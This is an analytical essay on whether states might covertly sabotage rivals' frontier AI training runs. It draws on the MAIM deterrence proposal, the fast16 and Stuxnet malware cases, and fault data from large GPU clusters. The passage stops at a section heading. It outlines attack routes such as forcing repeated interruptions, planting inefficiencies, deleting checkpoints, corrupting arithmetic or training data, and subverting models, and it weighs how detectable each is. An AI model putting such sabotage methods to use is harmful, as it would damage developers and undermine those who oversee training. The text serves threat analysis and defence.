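# Covert sabotage of frontier AI training runs by states that cannot steal the models

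## Why would a state sabotage a training run instead of stealing the model?

Covert sabotage of AI training is one state's secret interference in the computing work a rival uses to build its most advanced AI models, with the aim of slowing the rival down. Theft of the finished model is the better-known threat, but a state may turn to sabotage when it cannot get the model or when a copy would not solve its problem. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, Mahmood (2026) writes that a country that has fallen behind can either speed up its own innovation or hold back its opponent's.

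Most of the literature is about what states might do, and much of it comes from American authors who worry about China. The same reasoning applies equally to the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, deals partly with what the United States should do if China gets ahead.

### The parts of a training run

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. RAND, the US research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights start out more or less random, and training makes them useful. At each step, the software feeds a batch of examples into the model, compares the model's predictions with what came next in the text, and shifts the weights by tiny amounts in the direction that would have reduced the error. A frontier training run repeats this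 step for weeks or months to produce one of the most capable models of its time.

The examples, called the training data, are text, code, images, audio and video, much of it from the public internet. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A frontier run needs many thousands of them (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and together with their network, storage and software they form a cluster. The accelerators split each step between them and usually have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so one slow machine can hold up all the others. Something often breaks in a cluster of that size, so engineers periodically save a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

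Pre-training, the long first stage, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then turns this predictor of text into an assistant or an agent, using smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples, human ratings of the model's answers, and practice on problems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that anyone can publish material on the internet that may end up in pre-training data, whereas most post-training data comes from private sources and tampering with it generally takes an insider.

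Mahmood cites an estimate of up to $400 million for a single large training run in 2024, and the price has risen since. Yet the finished model is a set of files, so whoever copies the weights gets it without paying for the run or going through the months of waiting and failed experiments.

Security specialists classify the harm an attacker can do to a system by the property it damages: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply these properties to AI roughly as follows.

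| Property | What it means for an AI developer | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Weights, training data and algorithms stay secret | Copying the weights |
| Integrity | Nobody has tampered with the model, its data or the infrastructure | Corrupting the training data |
| Availability | The computing infrastructure works when the developer needs it | Knocking a data centre offline |

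Theft is an attack on confidentiality, while sabotage is an attack on integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity neglected but availability well protected, because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. That holds for outages in general, but a company that has planned for broken chips and power cuts has not necessarily planned for someone causing them deliberately.

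Among attacks on integrity, they also distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. An intelligence service that can corrupt a rival's training data may well prefer a model that secretly works for it to one that is merely worse, and it would then have no interest in delaying the model's release.

### What a copy buys and what a delay buys

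Suppose a state is twelve months behind its rival, meaning it would need a year to build the model the rival has today. Stealing that model's weights would close most of the gap at once.

Stealing a model closes the gap only temporarily, because the thief still lacks the skills and perhaps the chips to build the next one. If it advances at half its rival's pace, it will be six months behind again after a year, unless it steals again. Even so, Wildeford thinks model theft could let China stay competitive with the United States when its own industry cannot keep up (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). Theft would help even more if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, because the thief would then advance faster. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the theft of one superhuman automated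 researcher would erase the American advantage.

Now suppose that the lagging state, which is twelve months behind, delays its rival by two months instead. The rival makes no progress during the delay, so the gap shrinks only by the progress the saboteur makes in that time. If the saboteur moves at the rival's normal pace, ten months remain. At half that pace, eleven remain. If the saboteur's own development has stalled, it is still twelve months behind when the rival resumes. In general, a lead of *G* months becomes *G* − *sD* after a delay of *D* months, where *s* is the saboteur's speed as a fraction of the rival's normal speed. Even with *s* at 1, a state would need six two-month delays to close a year's lead, and it would have to inflict most of them on a victim that has had time to improve its defences. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that the number of usable methods falls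 to zero as each side strengthens its defences.

The value of *s* may be a particular problem for China. Mahmood puts the American lead at about seven months. He thinks Chinese developers keep it that short largely by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His evidence is mostly the regularity of the gap, which is suggestive at best. But if he is right, delaying the next American model would also delay the outputs that the next Chinese model learns from, so China would slow its own developers too.

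By this calculation, a state that can steal a model should usually do so. Wildeford judged, at the time of writing, that China very likely could take a model if it wanted to. If that still holds, the case for sabotage as a way of catching up is weak today and gets stronger only as developers learn to protect their weights.

A state can also have aims other than catching up. A state that is already ahead has little use for its follower's weights, but delaying the follower by two months would extend a twelve-month lead to fourteen. A state short of accelerators may be unable to make much use of a stolen model. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth of the AI computing power that Google has. Theft also leaves the rival's programme running. Barnett and Scher write that a government could interfere because it fears that the rival will gain a strategic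 advantage or build an AI system that nobody can control. Making a second copy of the model would not reduce the danger from an uncontrollable system and may increase it.

### The MAIM ladder

These fears are the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later restatement by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would threaten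 to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent danger to its survival, and the rival would expect this and hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible moves as a ladder:

1. Espionage, through which a state learns what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with data or weights, or hackers quietly degrade a run so that the finished model disappoints. The three authors liken this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
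3. Overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants nearby.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, and beyond them wider hostilities that no longer concern AI alone.

On a ladder that ranks acts by how provocative they are, copying a rival's weights is espionage and sits one rung below covertly degrading its training runs. The step between the two may be large, since states constantly spy on one another in cyberspace but rarely sabotage one another. Mahmood, who assumes that Chinese espionage against American AI companies is already under way, says that deleting checkpoints or taking data centres offline would be a "substantial escalation". Barnett and Scher observe that most historical cases of sabotage come from wartime.

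Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Barnett and Scher say a deterrent threat needs a clear red line that both sides know about, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do it. A developer that blames bad luck for its ruined run doesn't learn that it crossed a red line. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it deters the next one only if the victim works out, or is told privately, why the last one failed.

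Critics, including Wildeford, dispute whether the whole scheme would be stable. To assess motive, we need only ask whether a government would ever feel as threatened as the theory requires. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would come to expect disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence on its own (superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities across all strategically important domains). This is one analyst's estimate of what China would come to expect, not evidence that Beijing thinks this way now.

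### Would a state bother at present?

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest substantial resources in sabotaging AI at current capability levels. They argue that the United States and China are not in an urgent race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks) and that AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. In the past, states have reserved sabotage for military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a similar target once it is central to weapons and their development, which they find plausible in the near future.

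Their scepticism is limited to sabotage in a narrow sense, the poisoning of a model so that it performs worse. It does not extend to attacks that slow development by putting bugs or inefficiencies into the training infrastructure, which they call "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race. They also rank states as the most likely of all actors to attack the integrity of AI systems, a category that includes subversion.

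The signs from 2026 are mixed on how far the race, one of their two conditions, has changed. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reported an academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in its power. CNAS concluded a month later that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. The US and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

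The military condition looks closer to being met. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee in April that the Chinese military already uses AI to boost its combat power, mentioning targeting, data analysis and strategic decisions, according to The Washington Times (2026). These uses aren't weapons development in the strict sense, but they make the models, or their successors, look more like the military technology that states have sabotaged before.

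American analysts have begun to consider sabotage by the United States too. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, suggests that a state in second place might sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that the cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". CNAS is a think tank, so its recommendations are not government policy, and Stokes was writing about a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists.

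### Deniability, detectability and effectiveness

A government that did consider sabotage would have to judge each method by three tests.

Deniability is how far the responsible state can avoid being held to account, even if others suspect sabotage. It depends partly on attribution, which means establishing who was behind an operation, and partly on whether the victim's government is willing to act on what it finds. Banerjee and Aarne see the risk of attribution as a real constraint, because a state caught in an offensive operation against American companies faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

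Detectability is how likely the victim is to recognise deliberate interference in time to undo it. Noticing a fault does not count as detection if the victim does not realise it was deliberate. A victim can also recognise an attack without knowing who was responsible, so a method can be easy to detect and still be deniable.

Sabotage is effective to the extent that it delays the rival's capabilities, and wasted computation is a poor measure of that delay. If a developer has to discard ten days of a 100-day run that costs $400 million, it loses about $40 million and ten days. The financial loss may be reason enough for a state that wants to "impose costs on rivals", as Brookings puts it, but only the delay matters to a state that wants to catch up. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects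 of their cyber operations with confidence, and that these operations have rarely had broad and sustained strategic effects.

The tests can conflict, as an ordinary fault shows. Suppose a faulty network slows a 100-day run by 2%. The run finishes about two days late, and the engineers may never find the cause, or even look for it. To delay the run by two months, the same fault would have to cut the cluster's speed by well over a third for the entire run, and no team would tolerate that. The engineers would stop, find the fault and restart from a checkpoint, so the real delay would be the few days that the search and repair took. A failed electrical transformer that shuts the whole site for two weeks delays the run far more than the hidden 2% slowdown, but everyone notices it within seconds, and if somebody caused it, the investigation starts the same day.

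## What did earlier covert sabotage campaigns achieve?

Fast16 and Stuxnet, two pieces of malware from the 2000s, are the closest precedents for covert sabotage of a training run. Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's centrifuges, is much better known, but fast16 is closer to the AI case because it falsified the results of engineering simulations rather than breaking machines. It probably did so in Iran as well, and no one described it publicly for more than twenty years.

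### fast16

Engineers use simulation software to study events that are expensive or dangerous to stage. The software divides an object into many small pieces and calculates, in tiny time steps, how pressure and movement pass through them. Car makers study crashes this way, and weapons designers can use the same software to study explosions.

On an infected computer, fast16 altered the simulation program as the machine loaded it. The program still ran and drew graphs as usual, but some of the numbers behind them were wrong. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), which made the malware public in April, dated its main components to the summer of 2005. The security company's researchers found three programs that matched the malware's search patterns: the American program LS-DYNA, the Chinese structural-engineering package PKPM, and the Portuguese water-modelling platform MOHID. They could not yet tell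 which calculations the malware's developers had wanted to spoil.

A month later, a second security company, Symantec, supplied most of the answer. Its paper *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. The malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives, not with crash tests or other ordinary work. Its main routines took effect only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium inside an imploding nuclear weapon. They then gradually lowered the pressure figures, in the extreme case to 1% of the true value.

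The name fast16 had surfaced in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leak included a list of other malware that NSA operators might find on computers they had broken into, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The journalist Kim Zetter describes what followed in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In October 2017 somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne came across it in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years, until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, did so with the help of AI. It is unclear whether the victims ever found the malware.

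SentinelOne points out that a second calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. The developers of fast16 seem to have expected such checks, because they made the malware copy itself to other computers on the same network. An engineer who repeated a suspicious run on a colleague's machine would have got the same wrong answer and might well have taken it as confirmation. Only a computer outside the network or a real explosion could have revealed the error, and David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, believes that Iran's weapons research had by then given up physical tests and relied on simulation alone.

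Nobody has proved who wrote fast16. Zero Day points to the United States, Israel or another ally, largely because fast16 appears on the NSA list. That entry is suggestive but does not by itself show that the malware is American, because the list existed partly to keep NSA operators from colliding with other countries' hackers. Albright infers from the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium that Iran was the target, though he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria.

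It is even harder to say what fast16 achieved. In Zetter's account, engineers saw pressures too low to start a chain reaction, concluded that a sound design had failed, and looked for a fault that did not exist. Symantec is less sure, because when its analysts ran a tampered simulation, the material came out more compressed than it should have been, which might have made a bad design look good. They also think an expert could have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent. The Chinese security company Antiy says the errors were tiny, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, and did harm by accumulating (*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*). That is hard to reconcile with Symantec's figures, which come from the code itself and from tests with the software.

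The code contains a hint about how the victims reacted. The attackers supported up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and they seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Symantec guesses that the engineers noticed something odd, mistook it for a software fault and went back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then added support for that release.

Neither security company estimates the delay. Albright says the malware "could have been very disruptive", wasting time and resources and lowering morale. But Iran may have had little weapons work left to disrupt. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted this work in 2003, while Albright thinks research continued on a greatly reduced scale. Iran's designers had also run into real technical problems before 2003, and he thinks these persisted. Even a complete record of their failed simulations would not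 show how much time they lost to fast16 and how much to their own mistakes.

SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but it compares the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet became public. Antiy rightly objects to this comparison. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's developers were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005, about three months after the date in the surviving copy of fast16, and Stuxnet reached Iran in 2007. If the same governments were behind both, they were probably running the two operations at the same time.

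### Stuxnet

A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran ran its centrifuges in a heavily protected plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel built, interfered with their control equipment, raising the pressure inside the centrifuges or spinning them at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

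The attackers tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006 and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who authorised the operation. A Dutch mole installed the malware at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. Its designers wanted small, repeated damage that Iranian engineers could not trace to a cause, and they hoped to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. The operation stayed secret for almost three years, until a self-replicating version spread beyond Natanz and a Belarusian antivirus company identified it in June 2010.

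The Cato Institute estimates that Stuxnet disabled up to 10% of Iran's centrifuge capacity in late 2009 and early 2010. A plant that runs at 90% of capacity for a whole year falls only 1.2 months behind, or less if its engineers replace the broken machines sooner. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. The attackers had spent about two years preparing the operation and almost three years running it.

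Others think Stuxnet bought significant time. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), a Brookings book on offensive cyber operations, describes it as "widely credited with slowing Iran’s progress" towards a nuclear weapon, but this reports a common belief and gives no estimate of the delay. A better argument for Stuxnet's value is the suspicion it left behind. Zetter writes that after the discovery Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. A team that has to investigate every ordinary breakdown as a possible attack loses time that isn't reflected in a count of broken centrifuges. The loss may have been considerable, but I know of no reliable way to separate it from the effects of the programme's other troubles, and it began only once the operation was no longer secret.

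Slayton also calculates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. They spent most of the money on intelligence, because the engineering knowledge needed to break a centrifuge discreetly is largely in people's heads rather than on computers. But in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the full article behind her brief, she estimates that the benefits each side perceived were about a hundred times the costs. A government that cares this much about a rival's programme may spend heavily to delay it by a few weeks.

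*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) finds that the Stuxnet operation was complex and uncertain, and that such capabilities give stronger states a marginal advantage over weaker ones, contrary to the popular idea that cyberweapons favour the weak and the anonymous. In the description of a more recent talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay calls Stuxnet part of a set of campaigns that ran for two decades. Fast16 fits that description well, and it makes Stuxnet's own contribution harder to isolate, since several operations may have been delaying Iran at once. The only figure for Stuxnet's delay comes from the sceptics, and it is small.

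### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a general explanation for such modest results. Covert hackers work inside a system that somebody else designed, and they have to stay hidden there, because a victim who finds them can delete their malware and close the hole. This forces them to trade three things against one another:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its first effects.
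- Intensity is the severity of the damage to each target, together with the number of targets.
- Control is the attackers' command of the system they have entered and of the consequences of what they do there.

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes. If they try to do heavier damage or affect more machines, more people could notice. Careful control takes months of study and usually means leaving many possible targets alone. Maschmeyer argues that an operation can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control, and that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to shift the balance of power.

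He tests the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Two of them, NotPetya and BadRabbit, used largely the same code. The hackers developed NotPetya in six months and let it spread automatically. A quarter of its targets were outside Ukraine, and the US government publicly blamed Russia. The hackers then spent twelve months on BadRabbit, which spread only when users agreed to install it and which encrypted files reversibly. It hit about 200 targets and achieved nothing of consequence. The two operations illustrate the trade-off, except that 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia even though it was the better-controlled operation.

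Stuxnet fits the theory well. Its makers chose precision, which took years, and kept the damage low enough for engineers to mistake it for bad luck. They lost control of the malware when it began to spread more widely, and it was discovered soon afterwards.

Fast16 is a less complete test because the theory also predicts limited effects, and nobody knows how large Fast16's effects were. It was certainly precise, and its developers confined it to the victim's own network. It was probably slow too, since supporting up to ten software versions suggests years of work and a steady supply of intelligence about what the engineers were using. Its long secrecy shows that careful attackers can keep control for a very long time, but not that they achieved much by doing so.

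Healey (2022) objects that the theory's verdict of limited utility leaves out several key factors. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, accepts the trade-off but blames much of US Cyber Command's slowness on an organisation built for patient intelligence work. The writer argues that a differently organised force could act in hours where the present one takes weeks or months. Maschmeyer himself allows that advances in AI may improve attackers' control. If either the writer or Maschmeyer is right, a state could do more now than the history of the 2000s suggests. But better tools would ease the trade-off, not remove it, because a larger effect would still give the victim more to notice.

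### How far the comparison with AI training goes

SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of sabotage against extremely expensive computing work of national importance. Its examples are physics, cryptography and nuclear research, but a frontier training run also fits the description. Such a run costs too much to repeat just to check the result. The developer has to trust much of the arithmetic, as LS-DYNA users did, even though faulty chips sometimes cause silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message. A disappointing model, like a disappointing simulation, also has many innocent explanations, such as the researchers' poor choice of design or data.

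Fast16 is less comparable to sabotage of an AI training run when it comes to testing. It corrupted the results engineers used to judge their design, and they apparently had no physical test to check those results against. An AI developer watches the model's prediction errors throughout the run and can test saved checkpoints along the way. A saboteur could try to falsify those tests too, so that a good model looked bad, but the developer can copy a checkpoint to a separate system and test it again there. Independent recalculation would have exposed fast16. Repeating a whole training run as a check is too expensive, but retesting the finished model is fairly cheap. Retesting would reveal false test results, though it would not explain why a model that really is worse turned out that way.

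Iran also had a single national programme, whereas the United States and China each have several developers at or near the national frontier. Suppose the leading developer in a country is one month ahead of the second. Sabotage that delays the leader by two months delays the country's best model by only one, because the second developer reaches the same level first. To hold back the whole country, a saboteur would have to get into several companies with different software and staff, and each additional intrusion would raise the risk of discovery.

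Losing hardware would also set back an AI developer less than it set back Iran. Iran could not buy new centrifuges on the open market, but an AI developer with money can buy or rent more accelerators and restart from a checkpoint. Chinese developers have far less computing power to fall back on and face American export controls, so damaging their hardware might slow them down more than it would slow down an American company.

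AI training may be an easier target than Natanz's centrifuges in one respect. Slayton argued from Stuxnet that breaking into computers is cheap but using them to produce a precise physical effect is expensive. A training run is itself a computation, so an attacker does not need to know how a centrifuge behaves under pressure to spoil it. The attacker still needs to know how a particular developer trains its models, and much of that knowledge may be as informal as that of the engineers at Natanz.

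If the usual attribution of fast16 is right, technologically stronger states carried out both operations against a weaker one, so they are a better precedent for a leader who wants to extend a lead than for a follower who wants to close one. Maschmeyer does list high-stakes competition between nuclear-armed peers, such as the United States and China, among the situations where covert cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile. But he adds that they are likely to make a difference only when the rivals are closely matched and neither is growing exponentially. The leading American and Chinese developers may be close enough to meet the first condition, but AI capabilities have been growing far too quickly to meet the second. Rapid growth could also help the saboteur if a lead of a few months proved decisive.

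Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Stuxnet took about two years to go from first preparations to Natanz, and a frontier training run lasts weeks or months. In his reply to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. Few goals are more urgent than stopping the kind of project that MAIM is meant to deter. If a state waited until it saw such a project to look for a way in, the run would probably end before the state was ready to sabotage it. The state would therefore need secret access to its rival's systems long before it knew whether it wanted to use that access.

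## Could intruders in the cluster slow or spoil a run?

If a state's hackers already have secret access to the cluster where a rival is training a model, they could interrupt the run repeatedly, so that the machines spend their time restarting. Or they could let it continue and quietly slow it down or make the model worse. Both kinds of damage also happen by accident, because accelerators break down and defective chips sometimes miscalculate. Since 2024, the companies that run large clusters have published detailed records of these faults, which give a fair idea of what similar damage would achieve if someone caused it deliberately.

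### What an interruption costs

Large clusters fail constantly because they have so many parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that accelerators use to exchange data, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Even if each GPU's network link worked for five years on average, the first broken link would probably stop the training job within half an hour. (Five years is about 44,000 hours, and 44,000 hours divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes.)

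In a conventional run, one such failure stops every accelerator until the software or an engineer has replaced the faulty machine and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Counting the work done since that checkpoint, the average loss is

*T* = *C*/2 + *d* + *r*

where *C* is the time between checkpoints, *d* is the time needed to detect and locate the fault, and *r* is the time needed to restart. The first term is half of *C* because a failure can come at any moment between two checkpoints and on average comes midway. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, two minutes for detection and eight for the restart, an interruption costs 15 minutes.

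Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the figures for a real run. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. (Later papers often say that hardware failed every 2.78 hours. That figure comes out only if one divides the 54 days by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.)

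At 15 minutes each, the 419 unexpected interruptions would have taken up 105 hours, or 8% of the 54 days. Meta doesn't give an average, but it reports that more than 90% of the time went into useful training. All 466 stops together therefore took up less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes each on average, so 15 minutes is near the top of the possible range.

An intruder who doubled the number of unexpected interruptions would have delayed the run by a little over four days, or about five if the attack had continued through the extra days. Meta would also have recorded 838 failures where it expected 419. If faults occur independently, a total of 419 would typically vary by about 20 (its square root) either way by chance, and 20 extra interruptions would delay the run by five hours. Real faults tend to cluster on a few bad machines, so the normal variation is larger. But even a hundred extra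 interruptions would delay the run by only about a day.

### How well runs now recover

Recovery has become much faster since Llama 3. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner reduced every term in the formula. Its system inspects the machines every few seconds and keeps spares ready. It can save the state of a run after every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9%, so *C* falls almost to zero. It also detects a lost GPU in ten seconds, whereas the standard software waits about ten minutes for a machine that doesn't respond. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

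Meta does about as well on a larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95–97% for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 figures give a rate of 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server.

At 100,000 GPUs, however, restarting the whole cluster after every failure takes too much time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to ten, which can leave only eight minutes for training. An intruder who doubled the failures could leave none. Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training. This cuts the average stall to three minutes.

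| Training job | GPUs | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, 2026 (Salpekar and colleagues) | 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, whole cluster restarts | 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, 2026, only one group restarts | 98,000 | 80% |

Doubling the failures would still cut the improved system's useful share from 80% to perhaps 60%, making a 100-day run about a month longer. But a failure every 18 minutes is already 80 a day, so the intruder would have to cause another 80 every day for months, in a company that called a useful share of 44% "unacceptable" and rebuilt its software to raise it.

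Meta's engineers have also deliberately injected about 1,500 faults into dozens of training jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. The records of the 32,000-GPU job list the cause as "unknown" for only seven of 678 interruptions.

ByteDance deliberately prioritizes isolating faulty servers quickly over finding out exactly why they failed. In 19 large jobs, retrying resolved 23% of failures, and when the system cannot tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group of machines. An intruder's sabotage could go unnoticed among such failures, making it easier to deny. But the policy works because the cause of an interruption hardly matters to the run's progress, even if that cause is a foreign intelligence service.

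The exception is an attack on the checkpoints. If an intruder destroyed every saved copy halfway through a 100-day run, the developer would lose 50 days of work. ByteDance spreads its backups across machines that are unlikely to fail together, but this is meant for breakdowns and may not stop an intruder with administrator access. A copy that nobody can alter from inside the cluster would limit the loss to the work done since it was made. No engineer would blame bad luck for the loss of every checkpoint, so this attack would lack the secrecy that makes other interruptions attractive.

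### Slowing the run without stopping it

A slow machine is harder to find than one that has failed. Meta's Llama 3 engineers found that a slow machine often looked like slow communication somewhere in the network. They built tools to rank the possible sources and could usually find the slow machine by checking the first few. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

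Every cluster's speed also varies somewhat in normal operation. Llama 3's training speed changed by 1–2% over the day because GPUs run a little slower in the midday heat. If an intruder caused a slowdown of that size, engineers might well attribute it to the heat.

An inefficiency in the training software could be larger. During two long runs at ByteDance, engineers made the software 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as it had been at the start. The second, a production run, began with code more than a third slower than the code it ended with, and the company regarded this as an ordinary starting point. Banerjee and Aarne, who find attacks through planted bugs and inefficiencies plausible, could point to this to argue that a considerable loss of speed need not look suspicious. But the engineers found and removed the inefficiency during the run because computing time is so expensive. They would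 remove a planted one for the same reason, perhaps without ever learning that it was planted.

### When chips get their sums wrong

An intruder who wanted to spoil the model would have to corrupt its arithmetic without being noticed. The nearest thing to public evidence of the effects of such an attack is silent data corruption, a fault that occurs naturally.

Silent corruption is rare on any one chip, but a cluster has so many chips that it happens often. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of hardware faults in training, Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Chips that pass the manufacturer's tests can still develop the fault under the heavy load of training.

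The most careful experiment used real defective machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, borrowed 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests for this fault. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. Under these conditions two healthy machines agree to the last bit, so any difference had to come from the defect. The researchers then measured the damage at three levels:

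- **Single calculations.** They corrected the faulty machine's results after each stage, so that errors could not build up. On the worst machine, about 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, and some errors were enormous. Three machines made no errors in this test.
- **One training step.** They let errors run through a whole step and then restored the correct weights. The quantity of interest was the gradient, the set of adjustments that a step makes to the weights. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of its size.
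- **A longer period of training.** Here they corrected nothing. The loss, which is the model's average prediction error, stayed almost identical to that of the healthy twin. The weights, however, drifted steadily apart, so the faulty machines were producing different models that predicted text about equally well.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further on a narrow task, for six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models from faulty machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the training examples had been shuffled. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the model from a healthy machine scored 91%.

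These results are reassuring for developers, but they have limits. Each model was small enough to fit on one machine, and the pre-training may have been too short to reach the stages at which large runs become unstable. On the other hand, each model did all its training on a defective machine, whereas a real cluster would have one such machine among thousands of sound ones. The more important limitation is that the defects were random. Somebody who chose which numbers to change could presumably do more harm, so the mild average result is not an upper bound on deliberate damage.

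Reports from production clusters are less reassuring. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ByteDance ran on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It caught 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, equivalent to about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure in training. Without the detector, the other 15 could have kept affecting the models for an unknown time, though the paper doesn't establish how much worse the finished models would have been.

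Even when engineers notice an incident, they tend to look for the cause in the wrong place. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of such devices. When a run crashed or its loss jumped, developers usually blamed their own software and often spent days or weeks looking for a bug that wasn't there. In one case they restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six of the attempts, mostly at different points, while other attempts went smoothly. A software bug would normally have caused a jump at the same point each time, so the irregularity finally led the engineers to the hardware.

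Meta had similar trouble in its 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to just seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion had suddenly become extremely large. The engineers worked out which server was responsible for those numbers and found the fault there. So even a tiny error can be traced if its effects are large enough to make someone investigate.

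### Checking the arithmetic

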